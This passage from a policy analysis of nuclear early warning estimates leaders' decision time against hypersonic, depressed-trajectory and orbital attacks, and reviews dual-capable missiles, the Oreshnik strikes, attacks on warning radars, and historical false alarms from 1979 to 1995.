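Many officials have described speed as the main danger. In February 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, depending on its design and launch site. He added that the weapon "basically disappears" after the launch phase, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s nuclear commander defends deterrence*.

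"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and long-range ballistic missiles already reach about 20 times the speed of sound. To compare hypersonic glide vehicles fairly with the reentry vehicles that ballistic missiles carry, Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, modeled one of each with the same mass on the same rocket. They based the glide vehicle on the HTV-2, an experimental American design, and calculated its path from gravity, lift and drag.

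In their model, the glide vehicle starts its glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometers from the launch site, at about 6 kilometers per second. It takes a shorter path than an ordinary warhead, which has to climb high into space and fall back. But air slows the glide vehicle, which loses half its speed over the first 6,000 kilometers of its glide.

The glide vehicle arrives slightly sooner than a reentry vehicle on the usual ballistic arc. It takes 19 minutes to travel 6,000 kilometers, against 25 for the reentry vehicle, and 28 minutes to travel 8,500 kilometers, against 31. However, a ballistic missile can also fly a depressed trajectory, a low, flat path that is shorter than the usual arc and still mostly above the atmosphere. On that path the reentry vehicle arrives 2 to 4 minutes before the glide vehicle. Fetter and colleagues conclude that glide vehicles are no faster than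 weapons nuclear states have faced for over 60 years.

A depressed trajectory would also cut decision time at Minot. Tracy and Wright find that its lead over the glide vehicle grows with distance, so a lead of 4 minutes is reasonable for this long route. The warhead would then land about 25 minutes after launch, and the president would have to give any order by minute 16. Even if the Greenland radar detected the warhead at nine minutes, as early as an ordinary one, the president would have only 7 minutes to decide. The radar would probably detect it later because its path is lower, so the decision time could be close to the glide vehicle's two minutes. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that an old kind of missile on an unusual path could cause much of the problem that people attribute to hypersonic weapons. A depressed trajectory takes more energy to cover the same distance, so the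 missile may have to carry a lighter payload.

The HTV-2 last flew in 2011, so it may be a poor guide to newer weapons (Breaking Defense, 2021). Tracy and Wright accept that better designs would significantly change their results. A glide vehicle with less drag would arrive sooner, but no design could plausibly halve the flight time over these distances. To cover 8,500 kilometers in 15 minutes, a weapon would have to average about 9.4 kilometers per second, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Even if the glide vehicle in the model lost no speed during its glide, it would still need about 25 minutes.

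Hyten's figure makes more sense if the hypersonic weapon is launched much closer to its target, which the phrase about launch location allows. But a ballistic missile fired from the same place would also arrive in much less than 30 minutes.

### Submarines, neighbors and the southern route

The same calculation works for other attacks, although the inputs are less certain. All figures in the next table are estimates in minutes. The first two flight times come from the standard equations for an efficient ballistic path, plus a little time for the rocket's burn. The radar times are assumptions, and all three rows use the American figure of nine minutes to carry out an order.

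| Attack | Flight time | Radar confirmation | Decision time after radar | Decision time if satellite warning is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile fired at Minot from 2,000 km | 13 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ballistic missile from Islamabad to New Delhi, 690 km | 7 | 2 | None | None |
| Warhead sent from Russia to Minot by the southern route, in low orbit | About 70 | About 67 | None | About 60 |

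A submarine 2,000 kilometers from Minot would be a few hundred kilometers off the coast of Washington State. A missile launched from there would require no new technology and would leave the president almost no time to decide after the attack was confirmed. But one submarine carrying about 100 warheads could not destroy 400 silos, so the attacker would have to bring several submarines close to the American coast undetected, or use the one submarine against other targets.

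The capital is the obvious alternative target. A missile fired at Washington, D.C., from 1,000 kilometers away would take about nine minutes to arrive. If the attacker fired at the silos from Russia at the same time, the calculation for the silos would still give the full decision time, but the president might be dead before it ran out. An analyst should therefore calculate the time for both the leaders and the weapons, and use the shorter one.

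For neighbors such as India and Pakistan, the American nine minutes is longer than the whole flight, since an ordinary missile takes only about seven minutes between the two capitals. Crews with fewer missiles to launch might be much quicker. But even if sensors confirmed an attack in two minutes and crews carried out the order in three, only about two minutes would remain for the decision. Neither country could safely depend on launching after a confirmed warning, so each has to move, hide or protect its weapons for its deterrent to survive. Hypersonic weapons would change little because the flight is already so short.

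A warhead on the southern route would take longer to arrive but might be detected too late. Fetter and colleagues note that Russia's Sarmat missile could send reentry vehicles or glide vehicles over the Southern Hemisphere and avoid America's north-facing warning radars. An object in low orbit would need roughly 70 minutes to cover that path of about 31,000 kilometers. But if the first radar to detect the warhead were near the target, it might do so only three minutes before impact, six minutes after the deadline for the last order.

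In 2021 China tested a weapon of this general kind. Its glide vehicle flew most of the way around the world before coming down in China. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the test "very concerning" and compared it to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Hyten, by then the vice chairman, suggested that such weapons could be used for a surprise first strike.

A surprise attack by this route would still begin with a large, visible rocket launch, so the United States would know for about an hour that something had gone up. But the launch of a weapon into low orbit can look like an ordinary satellite launch, and an infrared satellite would detect little once the engine stopped. Most of the hour might pass before anyone recognized an attack.

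*Strategic Implications of Hypersonic Attacks from Space* (Hays, 2025) groups orbital weapons, depressed trajectories and glide vehicles as systems that shorten decision time. They do so for different reasons and need different remedies. An orbital weapon has a longer flight than an ordinary missile, so a radar that faced south could restore most of the lost decision time. A depressed trajectory shortens the flight itself, so no sensor can restore those minutes.

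### What satellites could restore

A glide vehicle that evades radar is very visible in infrared because air friction heats parts of its surface to well over 1,000°C. A reentry vehicle coasting through space usually stays below 27°C. Tracy and Wright compared the glide vehicle's infrared glow with the sensitivity of American warning satellites. In their model, the oldest satellites still in use, from the Defense Support Program, could detect a glide vehicle for the first 19 minutes of its glide. They estimated the sensitivity of the newer Space-Based Infrared System from a 2004 study and found that it could detect the vehicle for almost the whole glide.

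If satellites could confirm the glide itself, the president would not have to wait for radar. In the model, the glide begins about ten minutes after launch. If satellites confirmed it at 11 minutes, the president in the Minot example would have 9 minutes to decide instead of 2, which recovers 7 of the 12 lost minutes. This estimate combines two studies that assume different rockets, so it could easily be off by a minute or two.

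The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is less optimistic about today's satellites. In explaining why the Pentagon wants new ones, GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that current satellites do not easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic weapons that China and Russia are designing. Part of the difference may be that the two sources cover different weapons. Tracy and Wright modeled an intercontinental glide vehicle, which is fast and therefore hot. In their model, a vehicle slower than 3.5 kilometers per second is too dim for the older satellites to detect, and many regional weapons may never fly faster than that.

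Detecting a bright object is also easier than producing a track that a commander can trust. Within a few minutes, satellites have to separate the glide vehicle from sunlit clouds and other clutter, and at least two of them have to see it from different angles to establish its path in three dimensions. Tracy and Wright show that the glide vehicle gives off enough light for tracking to be feasible, but they do not show that the current system can do it in time.

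The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a constellation in low orbit to close this gap. Its tracking satellites will detect the missiles, and its relay satellites will pass the data on by laser. The agency buys the satellites in batches, called tranches. According to GAO, the constellation needs tracking satellites from the first three operational batches, the relay network and a working ground system to reach full capability.

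It is still far from that point. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*, reports that 84 of the first batch's 126 relay satellites had launched by October 10. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* gives 84 as the total for the whole batch, so none of its 28 tracking satellites had gone up. The first batch should start providing some capability in 2027. The agency has ordered another 54 tracking satellites for the second batch and 108 for the third. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* reports that all of the third batch should be available to launch by the end of 2029.

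A few demonstration satellites are already in orbit. GAO reports that in one test they tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight. But operators had to command them when to record, and the raw data took several days to reach the ground. The first operational satellites are supposed to find missiles without instructions on where to look and send the tracks to the ground almost immediately. Until they do, an analyst should not add the 7 recovered minutes to an estimate of American decision time.

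### What is lost without radar

Fetter and colleagues suggest that the United States might respond to a large force of glide vehicles by dropping the radar requirement. It could instead require one set of satellites to detect the launch and another to detect the heat of the gliding vehicles. The two signals look very different, so detecting both would be better evidence than detecting the launch alone.

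Agreement between two infrared satellite systems would be weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar, because the two infrared systems could share a flaw, especially if they share software. GAO found that several contractors for the first two batches of satellites use the same supplier for their infrared sensors and for the software that filters out clutter. Defense officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the tracking system. If that software mistook a natural heat source for a glide vehicle, satellites built by different companies might all report the same false track.

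The loss would be greater if the new rule also covered ordinary ballistic missiles. Their warheads are too cold for these satellites to follow easily after the engines stop, so the launch itself might be the only evidence. The president would have 22 minutes to decide instead of 14, but would have to decide without independent evidence that warheads were on the way.

### Warning times in China and Russia

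China has been building its own warning system. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The report adds that China's large ground radars can probably confirm the alert while the missile is still thousands of kilometers away.

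China has not published how long its crews need to carry out a launch order, so any estimate of its decision time depends on an assumption. A missile fired from an American submarine 6,000 kilometers away would take about 25 minutes to arrive. If the satellite alert came 4 minutes after launch and Chinese crews needed 9 minutes, as American crews do, the leadership would have 12 minutes to decide. If the crews needed 5 minutes, it would have 16. From 3,000 kilometers, the missile would arrive in about 16 minutes, and the leadership would have 3 minutes if its crews needed 9. These estimates apply if the leadership acts on the satellite alert alone, and waiting for radar detection would leave less time.

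The time left for a Russian leader is harder to calculate. According to Fetter and colleagues, analysts assume Russia can launch on warning, but nobody outside the country knows whether its procedures require radar to confirm a satellite warning. In the Minot example, that requirement changes the time left by 8 minutes for an ordinary warhead and 17 for a glide vehicle, so an outsider who calculates every flight time correctly could still badly misjudge how long a Russian leader would have.

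### Common errors

Published estimates of decision time often go wrong in one of these ways:

- They treat flight time as decision time. A passage that appears in PJ Media's *Could Hypersonic Weapons Make Nuclear War More Likely?* (2017) gives a hypersonic missile just over six minutes to fly from Islamabad to New Delhi, and then gives India six minutes to assess the attack and respond. Detection alone would use up part of that time.
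- They compare weapons launched from different distances and credit the difference to the weapon's design.
- They mix up detection, alert and confirmation. The American figure of one minute in the Minot example is the time until a satellite detects the launch. China's three to four minutes is the time until a command center receives an alert. Subtracting one from the other does not show which country has the faster system.
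- They apply the American nine minutes to every force. That figure is for launching all the silo missiles before any are lost. A president willing to lose some of them could wait longer.
- They report a single number when the inputs are uncertain. If the flight time and the radar time could each be wrong by a minute, a calculated decision time of two minutes could really be anything from zero to four.
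- They assume that a decision time of zero makes retaliation impossible. It means only that the threatened missiles cannot launch after a confirmed warning, and submarines at sea could still retaliate.

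## How to judge what an incoming weapon carries and where it is going

Even when sensors correctly detect an incoming missile, a leader may still be unsure how to respond. The leader also needs to know what warhead the missile carries, where it will land, and what the attacker is trying to do.

| Question | Evidence before impact | When the answer usually becomes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Which warhead? | The type of missile, the unit that fired it, any advance notice | On impact |
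| Which target? | Tracking by satellites and radars | Within minutes for most ballistic missiles, near the end of the flight for a glide vehicle |
| What intention? | The size of the attack, its targets, the political situation, messages from the attacker | Sometimes not even after impact |

Some of this uncertainty is unimportant in a very large attack. If 800 warheads are heading for the Minuteman silos, the attacker is trying to disarm the United States, whatever the warheads contain. Uncertainty matters most when only a few weapons are on the way, because they could be an ordinary conventional strike, a limited nuclear strike, or the start of a larger attack.

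### Nuclear and conventional warheads on the same missile

Satellites can often identify a missile's type from its exhaust, but no warning sensor can show what is inside the warhead. If the missile is dual-capable (able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead), knowing its type does not reveal which one it is carrying.

China has several missiles of this kind. Fetter and colleagues describe the DF-17, which carries a glide vehicle, as dual-capable, and the Pentagon expects China to use it against foreign bases and fleets in the western Pacific. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) summarizes a Pentagon assessment that the longer-range DF-26 would also suit a small nuclear warhead. China is probably seeking low-yield weapons, which the Pentagon puts at under 10 kilotons.

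The DF-27 extends the problem to American territory. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM and ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China lists the DF-27 as a conventionally armed intercontinental missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. That is enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States. No other country is publicly known to have fielded such a weapon, so until now an American officer could assume that any intercontinental missile coming toward the country was nuclear. The DF-27 weakens that assumption, but the officer couldn't safely assume that an incoming DF-27 was conventional either, because the Pentagon's 2024 report said the missile might also have nuclear and glide-vehicle versions.

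In the mid-2000s the United States developed a conventional warhead for the Trident submarine missile. Fetter and colleagues write that it dropped the idea over concern that another country might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

Mistaking a nuclear missile for a conventional one is also dangerous. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment imagines American forces hunting and destroying Chinese DF-26 launchers that they believe are conventional. If some carried nuclear warheads, the United States would have unintentionally destroyed part of China's nuclear force, and China might well interpret the attack as a counterforce strike.

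The two kinds of warhead are not equally likely. Erickson cites estimates that China's conventional ballistic missiles outnumber its nuclear ones by about seven to one, so a missile picked at random would have a one-in-eight chance of being nuclear. But commanders don't pick at random, so an officer can learn more from the circumstances of the launch than from the stockpile. If China had already fired 50 conventional DF-26s at air bases in a war, the next one heading for an air base would probably be conventional too. A single missile fired after weeks of nuclear threats would be much harder to judge.

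### What observers knew about the Oreshnik

These problems arose in practice on November 21, 2024, when Russia fired an Oreshnik missile at the Pivdenmash rocket factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and releases six of them. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, thought this was probably the first combat use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile, a class that can normally fly 3,000 to 5,500 kilometers.

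American officials knew the launch was coming. At a Pentagon briefing that day, deputy press secretary Sabrina Singh said Russia had given brief notice through "nuclear risk reduction channels". The Kremlin's spokesman said the notice came 30 minutes before launch, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*, and DW (2024) reports that the message went "automatically" to the American center that handles such notices. American officials also had their own intelligence. According to Janes, they had been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack.

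The contents of the notice are less clear. When a reporter asked whether Russia had said the attack would not be nuclear, Singh repeated only that the notice had come through the nuclear channels. Singh also declined to say whether American warning systems had detected the launch.

Even after the missile landed, officials disagreed about what it was. Ukraine first called it an intercontinental missile. Singh said this was probably an early assessment and that the two classes can have similar flight paths. The Pentagon still could not confirm how many missiles Russia had fired or whether they had carried several warheads each, which a leader under attack would have wanted to know within minutes. The impact had established only that the warheads were not nuclear.

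Washington had good reasons to stay calm even without knowing the details. It had advance notice and intelligence, the attack was very small by nuclear standards, and the missile was heading for Ukraine. Singh said the United States had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own.

Russia used the missile again in January 2026, this time in western Ukraine near the border with Poland, a NATO member. Lviv's mayor reported a speed of 13,000 kilometers an hour while investigators were still identifying the weapon. The intention behind the strike was harder to establish than the type of missile, and better radar would not have resolved the disagreement about it. Gak, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues (2026) report in *Russia strikes western Ukraine with Oreshnik ballistic missile* that Russia called the strike a response to a Ukrainian attack on President Putin's home,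 that the CIA had concluded Ukraine was not targeting any residence of his, and that the European Union's foreign policy chief took the strike as a warning to Europe and the United States.

A third strike followed in May 2026. Preparations for a drill can look much like preparations for an attack, and on June 12, amid reports of Russian launch drills, the Ukrainian Air Force warned that another strike might come that day (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*). No launch seems to have followed, since Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, still counted three strikes in September, and Ukrainian military intelligence gave the same number in early December.

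Putin has publicly blurred the difference between conventional and nuclear warheads. In January, WXXI News' *Russia says it used new Oreshnik ballistic missile against Ukraine* (2026) reported his boast that several conventional Oreshniks could be as devastating as a nuclear attack. The physics doesn't support it. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the missile's speed at 3 to 4 kilometers per second. At 4 kilometers per second, a kilogram of metal has 8 megajoules of kinetic energy, about as much as 2 kilograms of TNT release. Assuming a payload of two tons, the impact would release the energy of about 4 tons of TNT. A 10-kiloton nuclear warhead releases 2,500 times as much. The difference would be obvious after impact, so a government that can wait until then will learn which kind of warhead the missile carried.

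### Predicting where a weapon will land

Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines almost all of the remaining path. A computer can therefore use the missile's position, speed and direction at that moment to calculate where it will come down. The first estimate is rough. For a flight of 10,000 kilometers, the standard equations show that an error of one meter per second in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 6 kilometers. An early track with an error of 10 meters per second could therefore show whether the missile is headed for North Dakota or Washington, D.C., but not whether it will hit a missile silo or a nearby airfield. Radar tracking then narrows the estimate.

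A missile with several warheads can aim them at different places, so their impact points are not fixed until it has released them. Some reentry vehicles can also maneuver. Fetter and colleagues write that these vehicles can change course by hundreds of kilometers, but only in the last minute of flight.

A glide vehicle can turn much earlier. Suppose it still has 3,000 kilometers to fly and can change direction by 10 degrees either way. It could come down more than 500 kilometers to the left or right of its current heading, and it could also dive early. The defender can predict only that it will land somewhere in an area over 1,000 kilometers wide, which might contain an airfield, a large radar, a command post and a capital city.

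But the same maneuverability might let a glide vehicle fired from the continental United States at North Korea go around Russia and China, which a ballistic missile would have to fly over. Russian officers would then not have to trust a calculation that a missile above their territory would continue to Korea. Fetter and colleagues doubt that this advantage is large, since aircraft or a well-placed submarine could also avoid the overflight.

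They describe how an unpredictable target could lead to escalation in a war between NATO and Russia:

- The defender fears that the weapon is heading for its missile launchers or command posts, and launches its own missiles before it can lose them.
- The defender fears for its warning system, because losing it would make later salvos impossible to detect. To limit the damage from the larger attack it expects, it strikes the other side's aircraft, missiles and launch platforms.
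- The defender tries to deter the expected attack by striking valuable targets or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

Two things make it more tempting to assume the worst about an incoming glide vehicle. Glide vehicles often cost several times as much as similar weapons, so an officer may doubt that anyone would use one on a minor target. Governments are also vague about what the weapons are for. Fetter and colleagues point out that American documents describe hypersonic weapons both as a tactical advantage and as a way to attack enemy missiles before launch.

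When only one or two gliders are coming, the fear for missile launchers is the least convincing of these. Two gliders could destroy at most two silo missiles, and no president would need to launch the rest to save them. The fear for command posts and warning radars is more convincing because each side has so few. A single glider that hit one of the five American warning radars could do lasting damage to the warning system. An analyst assessing a new maneuvering weapon should therefore mark the area it could still reach when the defender first confirms its track, and check whether that area contains anything the defender has only a few of.

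### When one sensor serves two kinds of war

The same confusion can arise from attacks on things other than missiles. Entanglement is the use of the same sensors, communication links or bases for nuclear and conventional operations. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the battlefield, and that such attacks could start a nuclear war nobody intended.

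The satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and help direct defenses against them, so an opponent in a conventional war would have an ordinary military reason to blind them. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) says that China's military almost certainly plans to attack satellites in a war with the United States, and that it has enough jammers and lasers to do so with little warning.

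Acton identifies three ways the loss of US satellites could lead to nuclear use. The first is "misinterpreted warning", in which Washington takes the loss as preparation for a nuclear attack. The second is the "damage-limitation window", in which Washington fears that further losses will leave it unable to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons or intercept them, and acts while it still can. The third is crisis instability, the same "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure that exposed silos create.

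Losing a sensor also makes the next alarm harder to check. If an attack destroyed the radar on one route, officers would have to judge satellite alerts about that route without confirmation from a second sensor, when they had most reason to suspect an attack.

Russians see the danger too. The newspaper Kommersant describes a duty officer who sees a satellite link fail in the middle of the night. The link carries both missile warnings and encrypted messages between headquarters, because separate systems would cost too much. The officer has minutes to decide whether the cause is a software fault, hackers, foreign spies or the first step of a missile attack.

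### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has used conventional weapons to attack parts of Russia's nuclear forces and warning network at least three times. These attacks are the closest thing to a real test of Acton's argument.

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar stations that warn Russia of ballistic missiles. Commercial satellite images showed that the first attack damaged a radar building at Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later a drone flew more than 1,500 kilometers toward the radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, but no serious damage was confirmed. A Ukrainian official said that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian military activity. American officials disagreed, and worried that Russia might think its ability to deter the United States was under attack.

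Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time, published in 2020, allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical government or military sites if the damage would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces, according to a Harvard Belfer Center comparison with the later version. A missile warning radar closely fits that description. Yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons or announce a higher nuclear alert. It held exercises with tactical nuclear weapons that month, but it had announced them before the drones attacked.

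On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers. CSIS reports that the operation took 18 months to plan and hit 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 destroyed. The bombers are a clear case of entanglement. They can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine a strong reason to destroy them.

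Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond. On June 6 Russia fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities, and its defense ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". The attack was severe, but it was conventional and similar to earlier Russian attacks.

Russia's restraint is easier to understand given what it had left. The radar attacks left it with other radars and its satellites, and the bomber attack left it with its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, which provide most of its ability to retaliate quickly. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks could not have been the opening of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia could therefore find out what had happened before choosing a response.

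### A sensor report among Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Russia replaced its 2020 nuclear doctrine two days before the first Oreshnik strike. The new doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (President of the Russian Federation, 2024), lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. Two of them depend on what sensors report before any weapon has landed.

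The older of the two is "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The new one is "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" together with "their crossing of the state border". The text's examples of these means are strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic vehicles.

Neither condition requires evidence that the weapons are nuclear. A large conventional attack could satisfy the new one, so a Russian leader would not have to determine whether the warheads were nuclear before considering nuclear use. The requirement that the weapons cross the border offers some protection against error, since NATO aircraft that took off for an exercise and turned back would not meet it. But the doctrine does not define "reliable" or "massive", and leaves the decision to the president.

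Specialists disagree about how much the change matters. In comments the Belfer Center collected, the Harvard professor Matthew Bunn called the new text a signaling exercise and said Russia was no more likely to use nuclear weapons in the short term. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general, said that Russia had significantly lowered its nuclear threshold and that the West probably wouldn't believe it. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that a few short-range missiles from Ukraine would not meet the ballistic missile condition, because Russian thinking about that condition has for years concerned a major attack on the country's nuclear arsenal and leadership.

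Events since then suggest that meeting the conditions does not automatically lead to nuclear use. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, which could meet a literal reading of "massive". The attack on Russia's bombers did not fit the new condition, because the drones took off from trucks already inside Russia, but it arguably met the condition about disrupting nuclear forces. The doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it, which would have let Putin blame Ukraine's Western backers. He did not use nuclear weapons in any of these cases.

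A government's written conditions for nuclear use do not bind its leader either. The Belfer Center notes that Putin reportedly considered using nuclear weapons against Ukraine's counteroffensive in late 2022, and that US intelligence put the chance at 50 percent. Russia's doctrine at the time did not provide for nuclear use in that situation. An analyst can learn from such a document which sensor reports a government considers serious, but not how its leader will respond to one.

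### How far the record in Ukraine can reassure

The three Oreshnik strikes, two radar attacks and one bomber attack are evidence against the strongest warnings. They show that a nuclear-capable missile can fly toward a city, and a country can lose bombers and part of a warning radar, without a nuclear response.

Six events are much weaker evidence of how small the risk is. If each had the same independent probability p of leading to nuclear use, the chance of seeing none in six would be (1 − p)^6, which is still 5 percent when p is 39 percent. Few people would put the risk that high, but six outcomes alone cannot distinguish a risk of 5 percent from one of 0.1 percent, and even 5 percent would be intolerable if such attacks became common.

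The events also lacked the conditions that would make a mistake most dangerous. Russia aimed the Oreshnik at a country that could not launch nuclear weapons in reply, and told Washington before the first strike. Ukrainian military intelligence also thinks Russia has no more than ten of the missiles left. However, *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked factory letter suggesting that a guidance fault may send the missile tens of kilometers off target. An error that large near the Polish border could threaten NATO territory even if Russia had aimed at Ukraine and the defenders had calculated the impact point perfectly.

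In a war between the United States and China, each side's nuclear weapons could be at risk, and each could have reason to fear a disarming strike. China might fire DF-26s and DF-27s in large numbers, without notice, while jamming the satellites that track them. American forces might destroy Chinese launchers without knowing which were nuclear. China's surviving force could be small enough that losing a few dozen launchers mattered, whereas Russia could lose bombers and still retaliate with thousands of warheads. Ukraine's attacks tested how a state with a secure second strike responds to a non-nuclear opponent, the situation in which the theory of mutual assured destruction predicts the most restraint.

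## How sure a government must be before it launches

After each Ukrainian attack, Russia had time to find out what had happened. A leader with ten minutes to respond to an alarm has to decide how likely it is to be real and whether that probability justifies a launch. Past false alarms help with both judgments because they show how often warning systems go wrong and which signs reveal a mistake.

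### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At that time American officers judged warnings in up to three kinds of telephone conference, according to the report of a Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at unusual data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but the United States had never held one. In 1979 officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America, and only two threat assessment conferences.

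One of those two came on November 9, when software simulating a mass Soviet attack fed its data to NORAD's live displays and to other command posts. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown explained the event to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, received some data straight from the sensors and noticed the mismatch within a minute. The conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to formally assess that no attack was under way.

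By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that explanation a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command called NORAD, the supposed source of the warning, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The command's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles.

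Hart and Goldwater trace the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending an attack message with zeros for the number of missiles, and the circuit was randomly turning some of the zeros into 2s. Officers at the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each command post was seeing a different attack. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, the error came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

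Until then, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD added a display for this, replaced the attack message with an ordinary test message, and moved software testing to a separate $16 million site.

Official judgments of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when another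 call reported that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, though the time fits June 3 better.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, give the most likely cause of the Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was watching the Malmstrom missile field in Montana from a very low angle. The sun, the satellite and some high clouds over Montana happened to line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The computer reported one launch, then more as other clouds reflected sunlight, and eventually five.

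Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to validate satellite warnings. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Petrov decided in under five minutes that it was false, reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and told his superiors so.

Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, points out that Soviet ground radars showed no attack either, but this was very weak evidence when Petrov decided. Forden and colleagues write that the radars gave about 15 minutes of warning and the satellites about 30. Real missiles would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly another ten minutes. Petrov relied mainly on his belief about how Americans would fight. The five satellite reports were little better evidence of an attack than one, because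 the same alignment of the sun had caused them all.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, despite the popular account. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, says that standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. A satellite alarm alone could at most have led to a preliminary command to ready the forces for retaliation. Petrov still removed a false report from the system at a very tense time, and he could not have known what his superiors would have done with it.

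### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radars were working properly when they detected it. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews, and the rocket's path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine.

The Russian military had been studying the possibility that an attacker would explode a single warhead at high altitude to blind Russian radars before the main strike. The rocket fitted that plan, so it caused alarm even though, by Petrov's reasoning, one missile should not have. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, a general on duty sent the alert to the highest levels. Officers kept tracking the rocket, saw that it was heading for Spitsbergen and away from Russia,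 and ended the alarm. Accounts of how long this took range from a few minutes to half an hour.

Nobody outside Russia knows how far the alarm went. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and tracked the rocket with his commanders. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. The Russian press suspected at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's arsenal while the war in Chechnya was going badly. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

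### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' rule combines the chance of an attack before the alarm with the sensor's record of mistakes. Let a be the probability that an attack begins on a given day, and f the probability of a false alarm on a day without an attack. If the sensor never misses a real attack, then:

Probability that the alarm is real = a / (a + f(1 − a))

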